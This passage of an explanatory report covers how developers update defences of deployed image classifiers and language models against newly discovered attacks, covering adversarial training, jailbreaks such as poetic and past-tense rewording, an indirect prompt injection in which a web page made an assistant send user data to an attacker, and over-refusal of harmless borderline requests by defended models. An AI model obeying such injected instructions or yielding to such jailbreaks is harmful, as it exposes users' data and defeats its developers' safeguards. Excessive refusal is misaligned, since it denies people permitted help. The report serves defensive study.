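# Updating the defences of deployed machine-learning systems when new kinds of attack are discovered

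## What has to be kept up to date, and what counts as success

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Image classifiers sort photographs, check faces and screen uploads. Language models answer questions, write code and increasingly act on a user's behalf. Some people deliberately try to make these systems fail. Developers release a system with defences against the attacks they know of, and someone later finds an attack that those defences do not stop. The developers then have to change a system that is already in use without losing the protection it already has.

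This work has no natural end. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on. Developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice, and a new discovery may defeat them.

### What an attack is

An attack here means an input chosen to make a trained model give a wrong or forbidden answer. Attackers can also tamper with training data or extract private information from a model. NIST classes those separately, as poisoning and privacy attacks, and they need different defences.

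In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda by changing each number in the image by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit picture file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes. To find the alteration, the researchers worked out whether raising or lowering each number would increase the model's error, then changed every number by a tiny amount ε in that direction. The altered image is x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ), where x is the original image and J measures the model's error.

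Such small changes matter because they add up. In a simple linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the output by as much as ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs.

The usual attack on a language model is a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) put harmful requests into verse and tried them on 25 models. The poems they wrote by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average.

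In the panda case the attacker wants the model to make a mistake, whereas a jailbroken model may be right about its subject but give an answer that its developer wanted it to withhold. The image attack can also be defined exactly. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe an image attack by the set of changes it permits, such as every image within a distance of 0.5 of the original, and a computer can search that set for the most damaging image. There is no such formula for rewriting a request as a poem.

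An attack class is a group of attacks that defeat a system in the same way. A threat model is the defender's stated assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do. A defence suited to one threat model may give little protection outside it.

### The layers of a mitigation set

A deployed system's mitigation set is all the defences in force on it at a given time. For Claude Fable 5, a language model released in June 2026, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

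Adversarial training is the main defence for image classifiers. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a network that reads handwritten digits, its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested it with the same kind of attack used in training, which is the favourable case. The trained network's average confidence on the digits it still misread was 81.4%, so an operator could not have relied on low confidence to reveal the errors.

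For language models, the nearest counterpart is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model refuses a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, is a separate model that screens another model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Some of the blocked requests are harmless, and these are called false positives. Anthropic deliberately accepts some false positives by setting the classifier to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called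 the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Access limits restrict certain abilities to certain users. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI likewise planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first.

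Monitoring is meant to detect misuse that the other layers miss. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find new jailbreaks, as well as attacks spread over many requests that may not look suspicious individually.

### Four things people call "new"

A report of a new attack can refer to quite different events, and they damage different layers.

The mildest kind of new attack is a variant of a known one. With images, this may be a better way to search the same set of permitted changes. With language models, it may be another way to disguise the text of a request. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports automated campaigns of 50,000 such disguises, with confirmed success in at most 0.2% of attempts. The whole set of mitigations can be expected to hold against such variants. Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they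 face, were far more successful in the same study, so a variant tuned to a particular system deserves more caution.

A known harm in a new form does more damage. The poems are one example, and past-tense requests are an earlier and simpler one. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that moving a harmful request into the past tense was often enough to get an answer. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% with 20 attempts at rewording each one. Refusal training had covered the harm but not this way of asking for it. Adding past-tense examples to the training of another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, made it resistant to them. Defences that do not depend on the wording of the request should survive this kind of attack. A classifier that reads the model's answer still receives the same dangerous content, and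 access limits and stored traffic are unaffected. A filter that looks for suspicious surface features of the prompt is less reliable, because the attacks that worked in the 2026 red-team study relied on how the request was framed, not how the text was encoded.

A new kind of harm can come from plainly worded requests that use no trick to get past the defences. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons, but by the release of Fable 5 it was no longer certain that this was enough. It had reason for concern about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. It therefore redirected most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. The change also covered distillation, in which someone queries a model on a large scale to train a competing one. Before a change like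 this, the refusal training and the classifiers let such requests through even though they are working as intended. Only access limits and monitoring offer any protection, and the developer must decide what counts as harmful before it can fix the other defences.

Finally, an attack may reach the model by a new route. NIST separates direct prompting, where the user attacks the model, from indirect prompt injection, where the harmful instruction is in material the model reads. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a case from August 2026. A researcher at the security firm Adversa hid instructions in a web page, and when a user asked the Grok assistant to summarise the page, it sent the user's personal data to an address the attacker controlled. The instructions were also disguised, so the attack combined a new route with a new form,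 and filters that scan incoming text did not recognise the instructions.

In such a case, the user is the victim and has asked for something harmless, so neither refusal training aimed at harmful requests nor vetting users helps. Limiting where the assistant may send data and monitoring its tool use can still work. OpenAI reports Astra's resistance to prompt injection separately from its resistance to jailbreaks, which makes sense because the defences overlap so little.

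### A definition of success

Researchers long judged image classifiers as they stood at release, mostly against one type of attack. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, and every model did worse than random guessing on the worst attack. In their position paper, Dai and colleagues put the best score on that attack at 3.3%. Similarly, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models tend to be no more robust to new attacks than to known ones, and that static defences tend to go out of date.

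The position paper concludes that robustness, as researchers had defined it, was the wrong goal by itself, because it gives a defender no guidance once an attack succeeds. It proposes resilience, a security engineering term for the ability to recover from a disruption, and a simplified version called continual adaptive robustness. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) defines this simplified version compactly and proposes a way to retrain models to meet it.

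The definition starts from the knowledge set K(t), the attacks the defender knows of at time t. If T(P) is the time at which the defender discovers attack P, then

K(t) = {P : T(P) ≤ t}.

The set only grows. The next quantity is the worst-case loss of the deployed model h over that set:

L(h, t) = average over inputs x of the maximum, over all P in K(t), of ℓ(h(P(x, y, h)), y).

Here y is the right answer for x, P(x, y, h) is the input after the attack, and ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each input, the defender applies every known attack and keeps the largest value of ℓ, then averages these values over the inputs.

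If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this loss is one minus union accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack in the set. An example with five images and three attacks shows how it behaves.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Correct under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | no |
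| 3 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | no |
| 5 | right | right | right | yes |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

Average accuracy over the attacks is 80%, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each image defeats the model on three images out of five. *S2O* (2026) points out that union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy on a single attack. The two are equal only when the other attacks succeed on no further images. In the table the failures fall on different images, so union accuracy is as low as the individual accuracies allow.

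Dai and colleagues (2025) measured the same gap in a real classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, to resist one attack type, ℓ2, which limits the overall size of the change to an image. Its accuracy under that attack was 69.7%, the figure a developer who knew of no other attack would have reported. Accuracy was 44.94% when the attack shifted colours, 28.41% when it could change every pixel by a small fixed amount, and 2.08% when it slightly displaced parts of the picture. The average across the four attacks was 36.28%, and the union accuracy was 1.24%.

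Union accuracy covers only attackers who pick one attack per input, but a real attacker may apply several in sequence. The position paper gives a separate, stricter measure for such combinations.

The definition then sets two tolerances and a deadline. The stricter tolerance, δ_known, applies in normal times. The looser one, δ_unknown, applies for a grace period Δt after the defender discovers a new attack. The defender has to choose all three numbers, and there are trade-offs between them. Retraining from scratch on every known attack each time the set grows is slow, so it requires a long Δt. Using one general-purpose defence without ever updating it takes no time, but its robustness across attacks is so low that δ_known would have to be large.

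Suppose a company allows itself a grace period of 14 days, a δ_known of 0.5 and a δ_unknown of 0.8, and learns of new attacks on days 100 and 110.

| Period | Attacks in K(t) | Lowest union accuracy allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 100 | those known at release | 50% |
| Day 100 to day 110 | the same, plus the first new attack | 20% |
| Day 110 to day 124 | the same, plus both new attacks | 20% |
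| From day 124 | the same, plus both new attacks | 50% |

The grace period for the first new attack runs out on day 114. The second attack is then only four days old, and the definition applies a single tolerance to the whole knowledge set, so the looser tolerance stays in force until day 124. The CIFAR-10 classifier above would have failed at once if the company had deployed it with a defence against ℓ2 attacks alone and the displacement attack had appeared on day 100. Its union accuracy would have dropped to 2.08% or less, far below even the 20% allowed.

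Applying a single tolerance to old and new attacks has two awkward consequences. First, the company is allowed to let its robustness to old attacks slip during those 24 days, because the looser tolerance covers them too. The position paper's definition of resilience is stricter and requires robustness to old attacks to stay within the tight tolerance throughout. Second, if new attacks arrived every 13 days, the tight tolerance would never apply again.

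Only part of this carries over to language models. The position paper lists jailbreaks among its applications, and a developer can keep a list of known ones. But nobody can compute the worst case over all poems. Testers try a sample, so the robustness they measure is an upper estimate. The search is approximate for images too, but far more systematic. A language model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so any measure of success also needs a limit on false positives. The position paper sets an equivalent limit for classifiers, on errors over unaltered inputs. The definition also doesn't allow for taking a system out of service. Anthropic did this with both of its new models from June 12 to July 1, 2026, after the US government imposed export controls on them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

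Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Its stated aim is to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This aim includes no accuracy figure. It also concerns time, but measured from the attacker's first efforts.

### When the clock starts

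The main weakness of the 2025 definition is that it excludes anything an attacker does before T(P), the moment when the defender learns of the attack.

The position paper keeps separate knowledge sets for the attacker and the defender, and describes how they can come to differ. When a research group publishes an attack, both sides learn of it. But if a company's own security team finds one first, only the defender's set grows, and if an adversary finds one and keeps it secret, only the attacker's does.

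In that last case, with the same 14-day grace period, an attacker might discover an attack on day 40 and use it until the company notices on day 100. Under the position paper's definition of resilience, the grace period starts on day 40. The company must restore full robustness by day 54, working only from the attacked inputs that reach its system, without knowing the right answers for them. This may be more than any defender can do, and the paper lists the obstacles at length. Its simplified version requires the looser tolerance from day 40, but sets no limit on how long that tolerance may apply while the defender is unaware of the attack. The 2025 definition ignores the 60 days before the company notices, so the company complies fully until day 100 and has until day 114 to finish the repair.

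The later version is easier to test, since an experimenter can introduce attacks on a schedule and measure the result. It also captures a real failing, slowness after a warning. Grok's developer heard about the hidden-instruction attack in June 2026, and the assistant was still leaking data when the press reported it in August, at least seven weeks later. But the definition doesn't account for a failure to look for new attacks. If a company never searched for them and nobody told it about any, its K(t) would stay as it was at release, and it could meet the strict tolerance indefinitely.

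## Preparing a system for attacks nobody has described yet

A company can't retrain a model against an attack it doesn't know about, so until somebody notices the attack, the only protection is whatever the company put in place before release. Training can provide some protection if resistance to known attacks carries over to unknown ones. Design choices can provide more by limiting the damage from any attack that gets through. Both have drawbacks that affect users every day, even if no new attack ever arrives.

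### Training against one attack to resist a stronger one

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) distinguishes the source threat model S, the set of changes the developer trains against, from the target threat model T, the set of changes the attacker can actually make. If T lies inside S, the loss measured on S is an upper limit on the loss under attack. The paper calls the attacker unforeseen when T contains everything in S and more. The loss under T is then at least as large as the loss under S, but how much larger is unknown.

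The paper's answer depends on features, the numbers a network computes from an image on the way to its final classification. Write h for the part of the network that computes them and N(x) for all the versions of image x that a threat model N permits. The variation of h is

V(h, N) = average over inputs x of the maximum, over all x₁ and x₂ in N(x), of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖.

In words, take all the permitted versions of an image, find the two whose features lie furthest apart, and average that distance over all images. If the features hardly move, the attacker has little to work with. The extra loss under the unforeseen attack then has a limit:

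L(f, T) − L(f, S) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T).

Here f is the whole classifier and L is its average worst-case loss. The constant σ limits how sharply the network's final step responds to a change in the features, and ρ limits how sharply the loss responds to a change in the output.

The developer still can't compute V(h, T) without knowing T. The paper therefore assumes an "expansion function" s, an increasing function for which V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) whatever features the network learns. If such a function exists, reducing the variation on the known attacks also lowers the limit on the extra loss from the unknown ones. No such function exists if the developer trains only on unaltered images, because the source set then has one member per image, so the source variation is always zero while the target variation can be anything.

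Variation regularisation adds the measurable quantity to ordinary adversarial training. The developer looks for the classifier f that minimises the average, over training examples, of

max over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖.

The first term is the usual worst-case error on known attacks. The second is a penalty for features that move a lot under those attacks, and λ sets its weight. (Developers can use a close relative, adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, when they later retrain a model on a new attack.)

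The experiments tested each classifier on its own source attack, stronger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, an attack that displaces parts of the picture, and one that shifts its colours. An ℓ∞ attack may change every pixel by a small fixed amount. The figures below are for one network, ResNet-18, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Images and source attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Union accuracy |
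|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 88.49% → 85.21% | 0.33% → 11.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 82.83% → 72.91% | 2.48% → 12.59% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 60.92% → 51.53% | 0.40% → 3.11% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 80.56% → 78.01% | 25.68% → 31.82% |

The penalty helped every time, but it always lowered clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) somewhat. The largest single gain was against displacement, where the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifier trained on ℓ2 attacks rose from 0.76% to 34.40%. Even so, none of the CIFAR classifiers would have met the 20% minimum union accuracy that the imaginary company in the previous section accepted during a grace period.

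Training with a wider source threat model gave better results. Perceptual adversarial training covers many kinds of change at once because it uses altered images that stay close to the original on a learned measure of visual similarity. With a small permitted distance, adding the penalty raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.1% to 24.9%, but lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone from 38.8% to 31.4%. With double the distance, union accuracy was 27.8% without the penalty, and the penalty added one percentage point. Doubling the distance also lowered clean accuracy from about 86% to about 72%.

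Dai and colleagues also checked whether the expansion function is plausible. They measured variation on 315 saved versions of their networks for each source attack, and a straight line through zero bounded the results in all four pairs of source and target they tried. Its slope ranged from 1.00 to 16.12 and was steepest for a defender who had trained against ℓ2 attacks and faced ℓ∞ ones. The researchers acknowledge that their limits can be loose and that it is unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks in general. The target attacks in this check were also already well known, so the existence of the expansion function s is still an assumption for an attack class nobody has thought of.

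### How classifiers did on unfamiliar attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that forbids developers to train on the attacks in the test. The researchers wrote 19 attacks, 18 of them new. One overlays a wood-grain pattern, another adds snowflakes, and another shifts the colours in horizontal bands. An optimiser with full access to the model adjusts each attack to do as much damage as possible. Eight attacks make up the main test, and developers may use the other 11 to tune their defences. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength. The researchers also ran a study to check that people could still tell what the pictures showed at that strength.

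| Model | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by at least 20 points, and the network still scored low on the new attacks. ConvNeXt-V2, a larger and newer network, scored higher without any defence or that loss of accuracy, even though it got every image wrong under the ℓ∞ attack. A developer who had judged these models by the standard attack would have ranked them in the wrong order. Adversarial training was still useful on newer designs. A ViT-base network trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 25.8% on the new attacks, close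 to the best result, with a clean accuracy of 76.8%.

UA2 also makes models look more robust than union accuracy does, because it averages accuracy across attacks. DINOv2's union accuracy over the eight attacks was at most 14.2%, its accuracy on the snow attack.

The benchmark tested variation regularisation on attacks its inventors hadn't chosen. On a 100-class version, adding it to perceptual adversarial training raised the score from 26.2% to 29.5%, a real but small gain. On the CIFAR-10 version, combining ℓ∞ training with PixMix, a way of varying the training images, raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. Some preparation therefore takes extra computing but doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

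These models date from 2023 or earlier, but later work gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews the main ways of preparing one model for varied attacks and finds limited gains from all of them. New training objectives improve only marginally on plain adversarial training, and larger models and ensembles need too much computing for practical use. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested malware detectors trained against either PGD, an attack that follows the model's gradients, or MalGuise, which uses a tree search. Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD, and training against PGD gave no consistent protection against MalGuise.

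Even a good benchmark score would leave some doubt, because researchers design the "unforeseen" attacks too. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites earlier evidence that, in models trained from scratch, resistance to artificial image corruptions is only weakly related to resistance to naturally occurring changes.

### Attacking the model from the inside

Latent adversarial training starts from the observation that there are far too many possible inputs to search. Inside the network, the same information takes a more compact and abstract form. A developer may be able to push the network into a bad internal state without finding the input that would cause it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, compared the two methods. If h is the first part of the network and g the rest, the developer minimises the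 average of one of these quantities:

- ordinary adversarial training: the maximum over δ of ℓ(g(h(x + δ)), y)
- latent adversarial training: the maximum over δ of ℓ(g(h(x) + δ), y)

In both cases δ is a disturbance of limited size. The only difference is whether it goes into the image or into the numbers that the first part of the network produces. Some of the resulting internal states could never arise from a real input, so the model trains against some states that it will never encounter in use.

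The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with each method and tested it on 18 attacks from an earlier version of the ImageNet-UA work. They plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack and measured how much each method enlarged the area under the curve of best trade-offs. The improvement was 68% greater with latent training than with ordinary adversarial training, but on a text classifier the advantage was only 1.1%. Ordinary adversarial training left most saved versions of the image classifier less robust to the unfamiliar attacks than before. Latent training is harder to set up because the result depends on which layer the developer disturbs, and there is no principled way to choose the size of the disturbance. In some language model runs, both methods also strengthened trojans, which are hidden triggers the researchers had planted.

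*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested a targeted version of the method against jailbreaks, which the earlier study didn't cover. The developer disturbs the model's internal state to push it towards a particular harmful answer, then trains it to refuse anyway. Combined with a similar disturbance of the model's input layer, this cut the success rate of a many-shot jailbreak on Llama-3-8B from 16.5% to zero, and of an attack that writes the start of the model's answer from 48.8% to 6.8%. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. On an older model, the method used over 700 times fewer passes through the network than a defence that generates attack prompts during training. People testing the model by hand still found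 ways to jailbreak it.

Two years later, in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested targeted latent training more widely and found a gap in its coverage and larger downsides. Their robustness score measures how useful the model's harmful answers are, from 0 to 100, so lower is better. The results for Llama-3-8B were as follows.

| Version of the model | Optimised-suffix attack | Code-based attack | Harmless borderline requests refused |
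|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.79 | 22.34 | 9.97% |
| Targeted latent training | 4.54 | 19.24 | 38.44% |
| Target-free latent training | 2.15 | 8.32 | 19.52% |

The older method worked well against the suffix attack, which adds a computer-generated string to the request, but did little against an attack that uses code. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training that keeps pushing the model towards the same sort of harmful answer. Their method searches for many internal disturbances at once. It records the average shift that each one causes deeper in the network as a column of a matrix C, and maximises the nuclear norm of C, a measure of size that grows when the columns are long and point in different directions. The search therefore favours disturbances that are strong and unlike each other, and the model learns to refuse under all of them. Variety mattered more than number in a test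 on another model, where the 64 most varied disturbances gave as much protection as the full set of 512.

The refusal figures show how much the measured side effects of a defence depend on the test. A model that answers nearly every ordinary request may still refuse a large share of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Even the better result in the table is roughly double the original refusal rate, and it may understate the problem because the training data included other prompts from the same borderline collection. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) adds that latent training can severely degrade a model's usefulness and needs over 150,000 examples, although Chen and colleagues used only about 3,000. All of these experiments used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading deployed systems.

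### Does resistance to jailbreaks carry over?

Another approach is to have a second model invent the attacks. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model by trial and error, without examples of known jailbreaks. The model earned a reward only when its rewording of a request got past the defences and the answer still served the request's original purpose. They then trained a defending model on the successful rewordings and tested it on five families of attack that neither model had seen.

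The average harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a drop of 43.2%. To check that the invented attacks were responsible, the researchers repeated the training with examples of a known attack, PAIR, instead. Harmfulness then fell by 28.6%, and most of the benefit was against PAIR itself. Training on varied attacks seems to carry over to other attacks better than training on a single family.

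But the protection was uneven. Against PAIR, which adapts to each refusal, the CHASE defender's scores fell by only 20% to 28%. When the testers translated requests into less common languages, the score on one of the two test sets rose from 0.040 to 0.115, which is worse, though still low.

The defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44.4% of a set of safe requests that look suspicious. It answered 8% of harmless questions set in games or stories. Its score on a general conversation test dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the refusals and the protection have the same source, since fictional framing is common in jailbreaks and the model learned to treat it as a sign of an attack. If that is right, part of the apparent protection against unknown attacks came from refusing a style that many known attacks share.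 That part would not stop a new attack in another style, and the model would still refuse harmless requests from novelists.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) found much better transfer with smaller drawbacks. The method adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the components that let a language model relate parts of a text to each other. When trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% when the training also included two families of jailbreak. It let through 98.52% of harmless requests and refused 10.32% of borderline ones. The model may already represent the harm in a request well enough to need few examples of disguised requests. However, the average could hide a weak defence against one family of attacks, which attackers would then use.

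### Layers and permissions

Design choices can help against a new attack even when nothing learned in training does. Anthropic describes its safeguards for Fable 5 as defence in depth, in which each layer is imperfect but an attacker has to get past several. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, independently, only 0.1% get past all three. But if the same disguise fools all three, 10% still get through. One classifier combined with a limit on what an account can do therefore protects better than two classifiers trained on the same data. Adding layers also blocks more harmless requests. If three layers each wrongly block 2% of them, independently, together they block almost 6%.

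Limiting an agent's actions is the defence that depends least on recognising the attack. If the Grok assistant in the previous section had been unable to contact new addresses while summarising a page, the disguised instructions would not have mattered. But limits make an agent less useful, since an assistant that books travel, for example, has to send personal details somewhere. If users must approve every step, they may stop reading the requests. Limits also do not help when the harm is in the text of the answer, or when the attacker can misuse an action that the agent needs for its work.

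### The safety margin

To prevent harmful answers, Anthropic relies heavily on the safety margin. Its classifiers sort requests along a range from clearly harmless, through probably harmless and ambiguous, to clearly harmful. Without the margin, blocking would start only at the ambiguous requests.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why a lower blocking threshold helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1, where requests are ambiguous from 0.6 and seriously harmful from 0.8. A new jailbreak lowers the score of any request by 0.2. If the classifier blocks everything from 0.7 upwards, a harmful request that would have scored 0.8 now scores 0.6 and gets through. If it blocks from 0.5 upwards, the same request is still blocked. The jailbreak still works on requests that would otherwise have scored between 0.5 and 0.7, but these are ambiguous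 or probably harmless.

Anthropic makes the same argument without numbers. Many jailbreaks are narrow, unlocking only one specific behaviour. A minor one may reach only into the margin, or slightly into the ambiguous region, without reaching the behaviours the company most wants to block. Anthropic placed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor category. Narrow jailbreaks that unlock a particular harmful behaviour are more serious, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

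The argument assumes that the jailbreak moves the score by a limited amount. That is reasonable for a new variant, or for an attack that makes a request look slightly more innocent. It fails if a class of attack hides the request from the classifier entirely, for example with a code that only the main model can decode. The score then doesn't depend on the request's content, so no margin is wide enough. A margin also can't help with a harm that the developer hasn't thought to include in the scoring.

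A wide safety margin can block many harmless requests, as it did in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. The overall rate given in the previous section, under 5% of sessions, didn't show how heavily this affected one group. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about what was harmless, and the number of biology queries diverted to a less capable model dropped by about 85% in its tests. Much of the original overblocking therefore came from a classifier that couldn't yet distinguish harmless queries from harmful ones. The retraining also narrowed the safety margin, so a jailbreak now has less of it to cross before reaching dangerous content. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still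 generally blocks harmful and dual-use research content, and it continued to send queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

### More preparation or faster updating

Suppose a new attack goes unnoticed for u days, the repair then takes Δt days, and attackers do an amount of harm d on each of those days. The total harm is d × (u + Δt). Faster updating shortens Δt, while preparation reduces d from the first day, before anyone at the company knows there is a problem.

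In the previous section's example, the attacker had 60 days before the company noticed, and the repair could take another 14. Halving the repair time would cut the total from 74 days to 67, or about 9%. Preparation that halved the daily harm would cut the total harm by 50%. But if monitoring had found the attack after two days, halving the repair time would cut the harm by 44%, nearly as much. Faster repair therefore helps most when a team already finds attacks quickly, and a team that doesn't should work on detection and preparation first.

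The calculation leaves out the burden that preparation places on harmless users on days when there is no new attack. The number of such days depends on how many attacks remain undiscovered, which a team can only estimate. The calculation also treats harm as building up steadily. When an attack could get someone help with a biological weapon, a single success may be enough, and no repair can undo it, so heavy preparation makes sense even if it burdens harmless users greatly. For a filter that sometimes lets an unwanted picture through, a team can accept a weaker defence at release and rely on quick repairs.

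Permission limits that barely inconvenience users should come first, because their value doesn't depend on predicting the next attack. The team should add training for unforeseen attacks only after testing it on whole attack families kept out of training, checking the results for the worst family as well as the average, and counting refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A wide safety margin suits a launch, when the team knows least about how people will attack the system, and the team can narrow it as the classifier improves. Starting with a narrow margin and widening it after an attack would inconvenience fewer users at first, but it would leave the system least protected before anyone notices the attack.

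## Finding out that a new kind of attack exists

A company can start a repair only after it learns of the attack, which took 60 days in the earlier example.

Malware detectors have faced new families of attack for longer than any other deployed classifiers, and their record shows how quickly a detector gets worse if it isn't updated. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner trained a detector on one year of Android apps and tested it on newer ones. After six months, its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious (precision) with the share of malicious apps that are flagged (recall), had fallen from 0.99 to 0.76. Harmless apps change over time too, so new attacks may not explain the whole decline. When the researchers selected new apps for people to label and retrained the detector on them, it missed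 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method of this kind. Without those new labels, an operator would have had no sign of the decline, because the detector would have kept sorting apps as usual.

### What each source of discovery misses

A developer's own red team, the people it pays to attack its system, knows the defences and can work before release, but it tends to test the attacks that its threat model includes. Hiring outsiders doesn't necessarily solve this, as a case from August 2026 shows. Anthropic had commissioned a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, running the Claude Opus 5 model in Auto Mode, where a safety classifier replaces the user's approval of each action. The testers tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. An independent researcher then designed an attack for that setup, and *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi,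 2026) reports success rates of 60% to 80% in a small sample. Both results can be right, because repeating a scenario ten times measures how consistently the agent resists it, not how the agent would respond to a scenario that wasn't tested.

Government testers can also look for new kinds of attack, and they may be able to start before a model is released to the public. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic will give designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. However, nobody can observe before release how millions of users will combine a model with their own tools and accounts.

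Outside researchers outnumber in-house ones and try stranger things, but they usually can't see the defences, and some of their reports are wrong. Kovacs reports for SecurityWeek that after one researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic examined the examples. It concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A team has to check every claim, so the false ones leave less time for the real ones.

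Published attacks are easy for both defenders and attackers to find, and they can arrive in bursts. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and traced all four attacks to the same flaw. A defender who treated these as separate problems might write four narrow fixes and leave the flaw in place.

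Customers mostly report what annoys or harms them, such as a refused request. Someone whose jailbreak works has no reason to report it. The victim of an injected instruction may not notice it, since an assistant can leak personal data and still produce a good summary of a web page.

Live traffic is the only source that shows what attackers are doing to the system. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage after the claim about Fable 5 and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. How reassuring this is depends on how the company searched. If a disguised request gets past a classifier when it arrives, it will probably get past the same classifier when the company checks stored conversations. Traffic also doesn't reveal attacks that someone has found but not yet used.

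### An automated attacker in production

Developers can also train a model to look for attacks continuously. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a system for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf.

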